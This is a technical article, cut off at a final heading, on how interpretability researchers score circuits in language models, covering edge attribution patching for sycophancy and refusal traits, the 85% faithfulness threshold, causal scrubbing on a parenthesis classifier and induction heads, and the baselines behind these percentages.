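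The results also depended on which names were corrupted. Corrupting the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the name movers, while corrupting the first two names revealed all three with almost every technique. Heimersheim and Nanda later advised using narrow changes to explore a model. They recommended confirming a proposed circuit with prompts that vary everything it depends on.

### How the edges are selected

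Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Alibaba. They started from trait vectors, which are directions in the residual stream that separate the model's average activations with and without a trait. They call the stream's position along such a direction, a single number, the coordinate. They searched separately for the edges that produce the coordinate and for the later edges that carry its effect to the output.

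To choose edges they used EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a method that Hanna and colleagues introduced. There were 260,956 candidate edges before the refusal coordinate alone, too many to test one at a time, so the method estimates their effects from gradients. The score of an edge from component u to component v is

score = (z′ − z) · average gradient of the loss with respect to v's input

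where z and z′ are u's clean and corrupted outputs and the loss is the task measure with its sign reversed. The average runs over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, because the gradient at the clean input alone may happen to be flat even for an important edge. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative.

The corrupted endpoint affects which edges the method picks, supplies the values that replace those on edges outside the circuit, and sets the 0% point of the score. Changing the endpoint can therefore change the circuit as well as its score.

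Faithfulness scores also depend on whether the edges must form complete paths. For sycophancy, the researchers used one direction taken from the end of the prompt and another averaged over the response. The 3,000 top-ranked edges scored 103.0% for the prompt coordinate and 97.9% for the response coordinate. But these edges did not connect the input to the coordinate, and some led directly into the coordinate. Such an edge can deliver a clean value that the rest of the circuit never computed, so these scores are probably too high. With complete paths, the prompt coordinate took 16,451 edges to reach 101.3%, and the largest circuit they tested for the response coordinate reached only 77.1%.

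The refusal circuit was much smaller. For the corrupted endpoint, the researchers suppressed the model's internal refusal signal during a run. A connected circuit of 699 edges, 0.27% of the candidates, scored 98.8% for faithfulness and 93.9% for necessity on 64 held-out prompts.

### An altered coordinate or a changed instruction

The sycophancy circuits above come from an internal intervention. The researchers give the model an instruction to be sycophantic, then replace only the coordinate with its value from a matched run under the opposite instruction. A high score means the circuit can recover the coordinate after this replacement. It doesn't show how the model arrives at the coordinate from the words of the instruction, which is why Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu use the term "reconstruction circuit".

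In the other version, the corrupted run uses the opposite instruction from the start, so it differs from the clean run in everything the instruction affects. The researchers can then look for the edges that produce that whole difference. The table gives their connected reconstruction circuits and the circuits they found by changing the instruction.

| Corrupted endpoint | What the circuit has to recover | Edges | Faithfulness | Necessity |
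|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate replaced | Prompt coordinate | 16,451 | 101.3% | 87.4% |
| Coordinate replaced | Response coordinate | 14,656 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Instruction changed | Coordinate | 200,000 | 82.9% | 99.96% |
| Instruction changed | Preference for a sycophantic answer | 9,776 | 16.9% | 101.1% |
| Instruction changed | Preference for a sycophantic answer | 99,979 | 76.8% | 100.2% |

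None of the circuits for the changed instruction reaches 85%, even with 100,000 or 200,000 edges. The edge counts are not strictly comparable, because some of these circuits end at the coordinate and others run to the output. But the gap between about 15,000 and 200,000 edges is hard to attribute to this difference, since both of those circuits end at a coordinate.

The 9,776-edge circuit resembles the AND gate from the first section. Ablating it removes the whole effect of the instruction, but the circuit alone restores only a sixth of it. The model's written answers followed the same pattern. GPT-4.1-mini rated their sycophancy from 0 to 100, and the average was 82 for the intact model, 27 with only this circuit intact, and 20 with the circuit ablated. The necessity scores near 100% are weaker evidence for the larger circuits, because removing 100,000 edges might break the behaviour whichever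 edges they were. The researchers acknowledge that they did not run a random control of equal size for the behavioural tests of these circuits.

A further experiment helps explain the difference between the endpoints. The researchers measured how far the sycophantic instruction shifted the model's preference towards stored sycophantic answers, then replaced parts of the model's state at one layer with values from the opposite run. Replacing the response coordinate removed 30% of the shift, replacing everything else in the state removed 49%, and replacing the whole state removed 81%. These figures suggest that a circuit could reconstruct the response coordinate perfectly and still account for less than a third of the instruction's effect.

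Changing the instruction is better for studying how the model normally produces the behaviour, but this contrast covers only flattery that the instructions ask for. A model that flatters unprompted may work differently from one told to flatter.

A third endpoint, a steered run, gave the best-looking sycophancy circuit. The researchers pushed the model's state along the response direction and looked for the later edges that carried the push to the output. They set the steered run as 100% and the ordinary run as 0%. A circuit of 2,998 edges scored 91.6% on faithfulness and 99.7% on necessity, against 0.15% and 3.2% for a random one. Steering through this circuit alone lowered the sycophancy rating from 80 to 39, as much as steering the whole model. This is good evidence that the edges transmit the push, but the model may use other edges when it isn't being steered.

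The choice of endpoint doesn't always matter this much. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (*Induction Meets Biology*, 2026) studied how protein language models, which predict missing amino acids, recognise repeated segments. They corrupted one copy of the segment in four ways, including shuffling and masking. The resulting circuits varied in size but shared a core, and their scores stayed comparable when they were tested under each other's corruptions. All four corruptions destroy the match between the two copies, whereas the two sycophancy endpoints remove very different amounts of information.

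A changed prompt can also differ from the original in too many ways. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a search for sycophancy circuits in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using multiple-choice questions. When the contrasting prompts were unrelated text from Wikipedia or the web, the search failed because it couldn't separate features of sycophancy from features of the multiple-choice format.

### The 85% rule

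Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call a circuit faithful at a threshold of 85%, which was not derived. Hanna and colleagues had proposed it only as a goal for small circuits in GPT-2 small, and their method did not always reach it. On the indirect-object task, their EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 60%, measured by logit difference. Pomerants and colleagues also use 85%, citing prior work, although their model, data and task measure are all different.

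When researchers enlarge a circuit until it passes, the threshold also determines the circuit's size. For sycophancy, a connected circuit of 3,403 edges already recovered 82.0% of the prompt coordinate. With a threshold of 80%, it would have counted as faithful at about a fifth of the size of the 16,451-edge circuit. Its necessity score was only 59.5%, but the rule doesn't include necessity. For refusal, the researchers also joined an earlier and a later circuit to span the whole model. The combined circuit failed with 8,699 edges, at 84.87%, and passed with 10,699, at 85.61%, a difference of less than one percentage point and too small to matter much.

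The rule has no upper limit, so a circuit at 130% would pass too. This is a good reason to report values above 100%, which Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call overshoot, without clipping them, so that readers can tell 103.0% from 130%. The same applies to necessity, where 101.1% means that ablating the circuit pushed the model slightly past the corrupted endpoint.

### When the gap is small

The faithfulness score can also be written as

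F = 1 − (clean − circuit) / (clean − corrupted)

so the same error costs more when the gap between the clean and corrupted values is small. In an invented example, a circuit misses the clean model's logit difference by 0.3, in one direction or the other.

| Gap between clean and corrupted | Circuit 0.3 below the clean model | Circuit 0.3 above it |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95% | 105% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 130% |
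| 0.2 | −50% | 250% |

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) reports examples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on multiple-choice exam questions. It measures the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one question, the clean value was −0.04, the corrupted value −0.16 and the circuit's value 0.10, for a score of 215%. On another, the corrupted prompt did better than the clean one, 0.39 against 0.17. The circuit did worse than both, at 0.09, but scored 132% because the denominator, clean minus corrupted, was negative.

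They propose a bounded score instead:

1 − min( |clean − circuit| / |clean − corrupted|, 1 )

It penalises overshoot and shortfall equally and stays between 0 and 1. The first circuit above gets 0 and the second gets 0.68. The score still depends on the gap, so both circuits in the last row of the invented example would get 0, even though they are as close to the clean model as the circuits in the first row.

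Extreme percentages are therefore poor evidence that a circuit is bad. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested this on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. They found a separate circuit for each prompt, so extreme scores could not be caused by a poor fit between one shared circuit and many prompts. Most prompts scored well, but the score for one was still about 2,000 percentage points away from 100%. The worst percentages tended to come from prompts with small gaps. Before it was divided by the gap, the distance between circuit and model tended to be larger on prompts with large gaps.

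Ratios of behaviour rates have the same weakness. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ablated every attention head in several models and then restored a few that seemed to matter for sycophancy. Microsoft's Phi-4 agreed with users' false claims 1% of the time when intact and 41% of the time with one head restored, a ratio of 41. For Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 32% when intact and 58% with two heads restored, a ratio of 1.8. The differences, 40 and 26 percentage points, are much closer, and Pandey recommends reporting the difference as the main result.

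Another option is to leave out prompts with small gaps. Pomerants and colleagues kept only sequences on which the corruption changed the model's prediction. This makes tiny denominators less likely, but the score then applies only to those sequences.

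## A parenthesis checker: loss recovered and the constant guess

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, developed a method called causal scrubbing that also tests researchers' claims about what each component computes. The faithfulness scores in the previous sections don't test those claims. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Their most detailed explanation scored 72%. A program that ignores the string and always outputs the same probability would score about 87%.

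### How causal scrubbing works

A causal scrubbing hypothesis consists of two graphs and a correspondence between them. The first graph, G, represents the model's computation. The second, I, is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3. The correspondence, c, pairs each node of I with a node of G, and any unpaired node of G counts as unimportant. Researchers may redraw G first, for example by giving each attention head its own node, as long as the new graph gives the same output on every input in the dataset.

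Chan and colleagues explain the method with a model that takes three numbers as input. Under their example hypothesis, component A represents whether the first number is above 3, component B whether the second is, and component D whether at least one of the two is. The third number and component C don't matter. If the hypothesis is right, A represents the same thing on (5, 6, 7) as on (8, 0, 4), since both start with a number above 3. Swapping A's activation between these inputs should then make no difference, and C's activation could come from any input.

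In the ordinary model, a single input feeds every component, so changing it for A would also change it for B. Causal scrubbing rewrites the model as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. If all the copies are the same, the tree computes exactly what the model does. The experimenter then replaces the copies with different inputs.

1. Pick a random reference input from the dataset and keep its label.
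2. Start at the output. For each important component that feeds into it, draw a random input that agrees with the reference on the feature the component is supposed to represent.
3. Do the same for the components that feed into that one, but match them to the newly drawn input and not to the original reference. Continue back to the start of the tree.
4. Wherever unimportant components feed into an important one, draw one completely random input for all of them.
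5. Run the tree, compute the loss against the reference label, and average over many references.

Suppose the reference is (5, 6, 7), for which D is true. Step 2 might draw (1, 9, 2) for D, which is also true for this input because the second number is above 3. The inputs for A and B then have to match (1, 9, 2), so A's activation might come from (2, 0, 8) and B's from (0, 7, 7). None of these activations comes from the reference input, but D still receives one "no" and one "yes", as it would for (1, 9, 2). If the hypothesis is correct, the model's average loss should stay the same.

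More specific hypotheses usually permit more swaps, so they face a harder test. Someone who claims only that the whole model computes the right answer can swap outputs only between inputs with the same label, and a model that is always right passes this test automatically. But a feature can be so specific that no other input in the dataset shares it, which leaves nothing to swap. In the discussion under *Causal Scrubbing*, the post that introduced the method, the authors mention this limit and confirm that the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, because the algorithm visits a component once for every path through it.

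### Why resample

Chan and colleagues replace a component's activations with its activations on other inputs to test whether the component carries relevant information, rather than whether the model could do without it. The component does produce these resampled activations, but they have no connection to the current input. It may never produce zero or its mean activation, and substituting either can improve or worsen the output by accident. Either substitution also removes all variation in the activation, which later components may respond to.

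In one example, a model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but it was trained with dropout and has learned to use a third module, M3, when M2 is switched off. Zero-ablating M2 activates M3, so M2 looks unimportant. Replacing M2's output with a resampled value doesn't activate M3, so the model's performance drops. The backup name movers cause the same problem in the indirect-object circuit.

A resampled value can do extra harm by misleading later components, which Li and Janson call spoofing. This harm is still fair evidence against the claim that a component is irrelevant, because an activation with no relevant information could not mislead later components. But the size of the harm may exaggerate how much the component contributes. This matters for the parenthesis scores because misleading activations can make a model confidently wrong.

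### Loss recovered

The parenthesis model outputs a probability that the string is balanced. Its loss on a string is −log of the probability it gave to the correct label, which is 0 if the model was certain and right and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Chan and colleagues turn the average loss into a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

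L_model is the loss of the intact model, and L_scrubbed is the loss after all the swaps. L_random is the loss after shuffling the labels, so that each output is scored against another string's label.

Chan and colleagues chose shuffled labels as the 0% point because they want to explain why the model makes the guesses it does. Someone with no explanation could only propose that the outputs have nothing to do with the inputs. Under that hypothesis, causal scrubbing permits swapping any output for any other, which is equivalent to shuffling the labels. Chan and colleagues note that the resulting loss is higher than that of a calibrated guess made without any information. They also warn that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and mainly helps to compare losses.

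### The model and the hypothesis

The model has three layers with two attention heads each. Unlike GPT-2 small, it can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. It reads up to 40 parentheses after a start marker and gives its answer at the marker's position. Chan and colleagues tested it on randomly generated strings, 26% of them balanced, and left out the harder strings in its training data that were meant to fool such models. It classified 99.99% of the random strings correctly.

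A string is balanced if it passes two tests. The equal-count test requires as many opening as closing parentheses. The horizon test requires that, counting from the right, opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones. The string "()))" passes only the horizon test, and ")()(" passes only the equal-count test. If p(i) is the share of opening parentheses from position i to the end, the first test is p(1) = 0.5 and the second is p(i) ≤ 0.5 at every position.

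From earlier work on the model, the researchers believed that it runs these tests in three steps.

- Head 0.0 attends about equally to its own position and all later ones, and so computes p(i) at each position.
- The MLP layers turn these shares into passes and failures.
- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 bring the equal-count result to the start marker, and head 2.1 brings the horizon result.

They already had evidence that this account was incomplete. When they measured each head's effect on the final answer, head 2.0 pushed towards "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that fail only the horizon test. These strings pass the equal-count test, so head 2.0 should not have pushed towards "unbalanced" on any of them if it carried only that test's result.

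### The experiments

The table gives the main results, each from 2,000 scrubbed inputs.

| Experiment | Claim | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | – | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the equal-count result, and head 2.1 the horizon result | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b | As 1a, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first parenthesis is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
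| 2a | As 1b, and the count comes from head 0.0 at the first parenthesis | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | As 1b, and head 2.1 combines separate horizon results from every position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | As 3a, with a horizon test closer to what head 0.0 computes | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 4 | The detailed accounts of both tests together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | – | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

For each reference string in experiment 1a, the algorithm drew four others. Two agreed with the reference on the equal-count test and supplied the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0. One agreed on the horizon test and supplied the output of head 2.1. The last was random and supplied everything else. The loss recovered was 88% overall, but the loss was much higher on balanced strings (1.31) than on unbalanced ones (0.25).

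Part of the cause was strings such as ")(()", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but start with a closing one. Experiment 1a could substitute such a string for a balanced one, and the heads would then signal that something was wrong. Experiment 1b prevented this by adding the check on the first parenthesis to the hypothesis. The loss on balanced strings fell to 0.65, and the score rose to 93%. Chan and colleagues point out that the 88% score gave no sign that this correction was needed. Under causal scrubbing, using a wrong feature lowers the score only slightly if it is closely correlated with the right one.

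Claim 2a is that heads 1.0 and 2.0 need only the output of head 0.0 at the first parenthesis and the identity of that parenthesis. The score was 88%. Replacing head 0.0's output along these paths with its output on a random string still gave a score of 84%. The difference is statistically significant, but the claim about head 0.0 accounts for only four points, and most of the score comes from the other parts of the hypothesis.

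Another experiment, 2b, tested how head 0.0 encodes the share p. The head writes one vector, h_open, for opening parentheses and another, h_close, for closing ones, and averages them according to their shares:

output ≈ p · h_open + (1 − p) · h_close

The two vectors point in almost exactly opposite directions, so the output is close to

(2p − 1) · (h_open − h_close) / 2

which is a fixed direction multiplied by a number that depends only on p. Chan and colleagues treated this approximation as the important part of the output and resampled whatever was left over. The score stayed at 88%, which supports the claim about the encoding.

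In 3a, head 2.1 received input from a different string at every position. Each string only had to agree with the reference string on the horizon test at that position. This is a severe test, because head 2.1 reacts to a failure at any position, and some strings that pass the horizon test at a position still show signs there of being unbalanced. If this happened at a hypothetical 3% of positions, a string of 40 parentheses would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. The loss on balanced strings was 3.61, and the score fell to 77%.

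These false alarms arose partly because head 0.0 also pays some attention to earlier positions. For 3b, the researchers therefore used an adjusted share,

p_adj = b · p_before + (1 − b) · p_after

where p_before is the share of opening parentheses before the position, p_after is the share from that position on, and b is the attention that goes to the earlier part. In a string with equal numbers of both kinds, if one part has more than half opening parentheses, the other has less than half. Since b is always smaller than the earlier part's share of the string, the adjusted share exceeds 0.5 exactly when the original does. The new hypothesis therefore still classifies every string correctly, and its score was 84%.

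Experiment 4 combined 2b and 3b. Its loss of 1.22 is almost exactly the sum of their losses, 0.53 and 0.68, so the errors in the two halves of the explanation added up.

### Always guessing 26%

The loss with shuffled labels is high, at 4.30, because the model is so confident. After shuffling, 61% of the outputs still match their labels by chance, since most strings are unbalanced. The other 39% produce nearly all of the loss, averaging about 11 each. A loss of 11 means the model gave the shuffled label a probability of about 1 in 60,000.

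Someone who knew only that 26% of the strings are balanced could do far better by giving every string a 26% chance. The loss would be

−(0.26 · log 0.26 + 0.74 · log 0.74) = 0.573

The next table adds this constant guess and a column that uses it as the 0% point. The constant guess's 87% and the last column come from putting the losses into the formula above and don't appear in the write-up by Chan and colleagues.

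| Predictor | Loss | Score with shuffled labels as 0% | Score with the constant guess as 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| 1b | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| 1a | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| 2a | 0.55 | 88% | 4% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 0% |
| 3b | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| 3a | 0.97 | 77% | −69% |
| 4 | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | −651% |

A drop of one point on the original scale is a drop of about 7.5 points on the new one. Only 1b is clearly better than the constant guess. The losses for 1a and 2a have standard errors of 0.04, or about seven points on the new scale, so neither can be reliably distinguished from the constant guess.

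One author raised this problem in a comment on the online version after publication, comparing the constant guess to a rock and conceding that the original table should probably have included this baseline. The author still considered the explanation meaningful. Causal scrubbing preserves the variation in the model's activations, and the model is very confident, so a scrubbed model, unlike the constant guess, tends to be very confident when it is wrong. The author expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs to fit the data would make them much better than the constant guess. Tao Lin, who wrote the project's software, replied that he did not object to evaluations in which models do worse than rocks, but that nobody else would care about such numbers without "very extensive justification".

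The published accuracies allow a rough check of this defence. In experiment 4, the scrubbed model was right on 82% of strings, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%. Keeping the scrubbed model's answers but giving each one a probability of 82% reduces the loss to 0.47, which beats the constant guess and scores about 18% on the stricter scale. A rescaling that also used the confidence of each output could score higher. The author was therefore right that the scrubbed outputs contain useful information, but this simple correction gives only a modest advantage over the constant guess.

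Shuffled labels correspond to the empty hypothesis, so they are a reasonable baseline for comparing hypotheses about the same model. But they are a poor guide to whether an explanation captures much of what the model has learned about the strings, because a constant guess that ignores the strings already recovers 87% of the loss. Chan and colleagues found the scores "not obviously good or bad", only better or worse than one another.

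### A higher score for the wrong reason

The researchers made 3a more specific in two further experiments. Head 2.1 reads the residual stream at each position, which is a sum of terms, and in 3a the whole sum at a position came from one string. In 3d, the researchers claimed that only the outputs of the first attention layer and the first two MLP layers matter. They took these three terms from one string that agreed on the horizon test and the remaining terms from a random string. In 3c, they took each of the three from a separate string. The score rose from 77% in 3a to 81% in 3d and 84% in 3c.

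A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, which would normally lower its score or leave it unchanged. Chan and colleagues think the extra swaps raised the score here by diluting the false alarms. Any sign that a string is unbalanced reaches head 2.1 at full strength when the whole sum comes from that string. When the terms come from several strings, only some of them may contain the sign, so the head is less likely to react. The resulting gain in the scrubbed model's accuracy isn't evidence that the hypothesis is more accurate.

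They therefore reject both gains. A hypothesis that allows the terms to be drawn from separate strings also allows them to be drawn from the same string, as in experiment 3a. The 84% for 3c would look as good as the 84% for 3b to someone who had not run 3a, even though only the 3b result came from a real improvement in the hypothesis.

Another example shows how a false hypothesis can bring in information that the model doesn't have. A model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, which it can't compute. On easy questions, it gains 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, so it guesses. On hard questions, it would gain 10 or lose 20, so it answers "I don't know" and scores 0. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, it averages 0.25 points per question.

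Suppose someone claims that the model outputs the correct answer on hard questions. Causal scrubbing may then replace a hard question with any input that has the same output under the hypothesis. Half the time, this is an easy question on which the model happened to guess the bit that is correct for the hard question. The scrubbed model then gives the right answer and earns 10 points. Its overall average is about 2.6, ten times the real model's, because the swaps are chosen using the correct answers.

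### Errors that cancel

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested causal scrubbing on small hand-built programs whose workings they knew, and found that it often worked well. For a program that adds four digits in a particular order, they tried 24 hypotheses about the order. The correct one had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for random labels, and the loss rose as the hypotheses got more of the order wrong.

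Scheurer and colleagues' first false positive was a program that should output 1 if its two input bits differ and 0 if they match. It always outputs the first bit instead, so it is right half the time. Under the false hypothesis that it outputs the second bit, causal scrubbing may change the first bit freely. The scrubbed program is then right half the time on every input, so the average loss stays at 0.5. They count this as 100% of the loss recovered. Strictly speaking, the score is undefined, because random labels also give a loss of 0.5 and the formula divides zero by zero.

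The second example avoids this difficulty. A program has to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1, but its total is 2 too high. Its average error is therefore 2, compared with 6 for random labels. To test the false hypothesis that the last number doesn't matter, causal scrubbing replaces that number with a random draw. Half the time, the draw matches the original number, and the error remains 2. A quarter of the time, −1 replaces +1, which happens to correct the total. In the remaining quarter, +1 replaces −1, and the error becomes 4. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis scores exactly 100%.

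Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation, and they found it mainly in programs that do poorly on their task. This is because a swap can offset damage on some inputs only by improving the loss on others. The parenthesis model has almost no loss left to improve, so cancellation across inputs can hardly have inflated its scores. The risk is greater for language models, which are often wrong about the next word.

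Chan and colleagues warn that a hypothesis can appear to explain everything if it leaves out both helpful and opposing components, because their effects can cancel. Heimersheim and Nanda give the same warning about circuits.

Scheurer and colleagues also point out that, even when nothing cancels, a perfect score doesn't show which sorting algorithm the model uses if a single node of the hypothesis stands for "sorts the list". A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* notes that the test could distinguish between algorithms if the node were split into the steps of a particular one.

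### Looking at single examples

Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss recovered on each input instead of the average, and they report that Redwood's researchers had begun to look at the loss on each input. In the sum example, this exposes the false hypothesis, because the real program has an error of 2 on every list, but after scrubbing the expected error is 1 for lists that end in +1 and 3 for lists that end in −1.

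A commenter on the post suggested comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's, without using the labels. One causal scrubbing author objected that this would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise in the model, even if the noise has no effect on average performance. The commenter replied that something with no average effect on one dataset might matter a great deal on another. The reply seems stronger when someone claims to have found the mechanism, since a mechanism should account for individual outputs. The objection has more force if the aim is only to explain why the average loss is low.

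### An adversary who chooses the swaps

Chan and colleagues also propose letting an adversary add claims to a hypothesis. The joined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and added claims permit it. If the added claims change the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. Against 3c, the adversary would require all the terms at a position to come from the same string. That turns the experiment back into 3a, and the score drops to 77%. The researchers had not worked out how to join two hypotheses that redraw the model's graph in incompatible ways.

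Joining would not catch the false hypothesis in the sum example. Whatever the adversary adds, the algorithm still draws the last number at random from some group of lists. Within any group, it replaces −1 with +1 as often as +1 with −1, so the average error stays at 2.

Commenters on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* discussed a stronger version, in which the adversary picks the worst swap that the hypothesis allows. In the sum example, the adversary would set the last number in every list to +1. The error would stay at 2 for half the lists and rise to 4 for the other half, averaging 3. Loss recovered would be (6 − 3) / (6 − 2), or 75%, so the hypothesis would no longer look perfect.

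One author expected such a worst-case score to reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is. For example, head 2.1 in the parenthesis model reacts to a single bad position, so an adversary could probably find a damaging swap for almost any balanced string, even under a hypothesis with only small mistakes. Both 3a and 3b would then score very badly, even though 3b describes the model better.

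## Induction heads in a two-layer model: reading a low score

Researchers at Redwood also used causal scrubbing on a small language model to test the standard explanation of how such models continue a phrase that has appeared before. According to *Causal Scrubbing*, this explanation recovered only 35% of the loss, and five revisions raised the score to 89%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that he didn't know what such numbers meant. Others disagree about whether a low score discredits the explanation or the test.

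### The textbook account

If a story has already mentioned "Mr. Dursley", a language model that reads "Mrs. Durs" will probably predict "ley". More generally, after text of the form A B … A, the model predicts B. Researchers call this induction, and in 2021 Elhage and colleagues explained it with two attention heads.

An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, then copies a value from the positions that match best. On the textbook account, a previous-token head in an early layer records at B's position that A came just before it. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches this record, so it copies B and raises B's logit. Redwood's researchers tested three claims in this account: the query depends only on the current token, the key only on the previous-token head, and the value only on the token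 to be copied.

Their model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. They identified head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads by looking at where each head attends. They scored the model's predictions on ordinary web text, only after tokens where induction often helps, whether or not it helped in that passage.

The 0% point was far more demanding than in the parenthesis experiments. Instead of shuffling labels, the researchers fed the two induction heads an unrelated text and left the rest of the model alone. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so the score was

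loss recovered = (0.213 − L_scrubbed) / (0.213 − 0.160)

A score of 35% therefore means a loss of about 0.194. If the 0% point had been a loss of 2.0 (an invented figure), the same loss would have scored 98%. The score is low partly because it does not count anything the rest of the model does.

### Five revisions

The table gives the score for each claim alone and for all three together.

| Version | What changed | Query | Key | Value | All three |
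|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | – | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1 | All first-layer heads contribute, through their typical attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2 | Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3 | Four first-layer heads run without scrubbing | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4 | Three of these heads count as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
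| 5 | The previous-token head has typical and atypical positions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Several first-layer heads attend heavily to the token at their own position, so that token's representation has changed in a predictable way by the second layer. The induction heads may have learned to use the changed form. The first revision allows for this but still takes the first layer's attention weights from an unrelated text, so only the usual pattern of attention can raise the score.

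The second revision lets queries and keys draw on three tokens instead of one. A longer match is better evidence that the text is repeating. In the Dursley example, the name is three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley", and the first two match.

The third revision deals with three heads that often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. In the first layer, this gives the same output as attending to the current token alone, because the copies are identical. But with attention weights from another text, these heads attend to tokens that don't match. The researchers stopped scrubbing these three heads and the previous-token head, and the score rose to 91%. They were not satisfied, because this version doesn't specify what the four heads do.

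The fourth revision again makes a claim about three of the heads. It splits each head's output into what the head would produce if it attended only to the current token, plus a remainder, and replaces that remainder with the one from another text. The score falls to 86%, but the hypothesis is much more specific.

The last revision accounts for exceptions in the previous-token head. For example, at the "ve" in "I've", the head skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical ones and swapped attention patterns only within each group. They think this version is clearly wrong to some extent because it treats quite different exceptions as interchangeable, but it scores three points higher than the fourth version.

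In every version, the score for all three claims together is within two points of the product of their separate scores. For the naive account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36%, and the measured score is 35%. The scores probably multiply in this way because an induction head needs a usable query, key and value at the same time, so damage to one compounds damage to the others. A score of 35% therefore doesn't mean that about two thirds of the account is wrong. Some researchers who had written an earlier paper on induction heads had guessed roughly this score when the Redwood team described the experiment to them.

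### Path patching and parroting

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, studied induction in the same kind of model with a more general form of path patching, the method Wang and colleagues had used. It runs the routes that a hypothesis calls important on the real text and all the others on a single unrelated text, and it makes no claim about what the components compute. The score is

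proportion explained = 1 − (average |patched loss − original loss|) / (the same average with the induction heads disabled)

The absolute value keeps gains and losses on different tokens from cancelling. In one passage, the original model predicted a second "Folk" after "Newport Folk … Newport", but the text continued with "Jazz". The patched model was worse at induction, so it did better on this token, and the score counts that improvement as an error.

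On this stricter measure, with all tokens included, the textbook account explained 28.2%. Changes much like Redwood's first two revisions raised this to 48.6% and then 55.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked at individual tokens where the patched model did worse than the original. Many were words that had appeared earlier, such as "Newport". They concluded that head 1.5 also raises the probability of words that have already appeared, whatever came before them, a cruder behavior they call parroting. Adding the routes needed for parroting brought the score to 73.5%.

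### The indirect-object circuit under a stricter test

Alexandre Variengien, who helped find the indirect-object circuit, later tested it at Redwood with causal scrubbing. With every MLP layer left unrestricted, as in the original study, the circuit kept 50% of the model's logit difference. When Variengien also restricted the routes through the MLP layers, it kept 22%. The 50% figure is an average over 100 prompts. Results varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points, but the average should be accurate to about six points.

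The original faithfulness score was 87%. Variengien attributes the gap to resampling, which does more damage here than mean ablation, and to testing paths instead of whole heads. Miller and colleagues got a median well over 100% when they tested the circuit's edges, so restricting the connections doesn't always lower the score. Variengien still thought the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour. But many other paths also matter, and Variengien knew of no short way to describe them.

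### False, incomplete or too strictly tested

Allowing for longer matches improved the score in both studies, so queries in this model depend on more than the current token, contrary to one part of the naive induction account.

The textbook account could describe induction correctly and still score poorly, because head 1.5 has a second function, parroting. By the losses Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report, their hypothesis before they added parroting explained 76% of the effect on text where induction helps, but only 46% on text where it helps to copy any repeated word.

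The test also caused some of the shortfall. The score rose by ten points between the second and fourth revisions, mainly because the researchers found a better way to express the claim that three heads respond to the current token. *Causal Scrubbing* acknowledges the related problem that the method permits only exact matches, even though researchers would accept approximate explanations.

A hypothesis can still pass a strict test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that eight of GPT-2 small's 144 heads were enough for a score of 98% when the model completes phrases such as "The organization estimates that 40-". Their claim was much easier to satisfy, since they only identified which heads matter and left the MLP layers intact.

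### The dispute over the numbers

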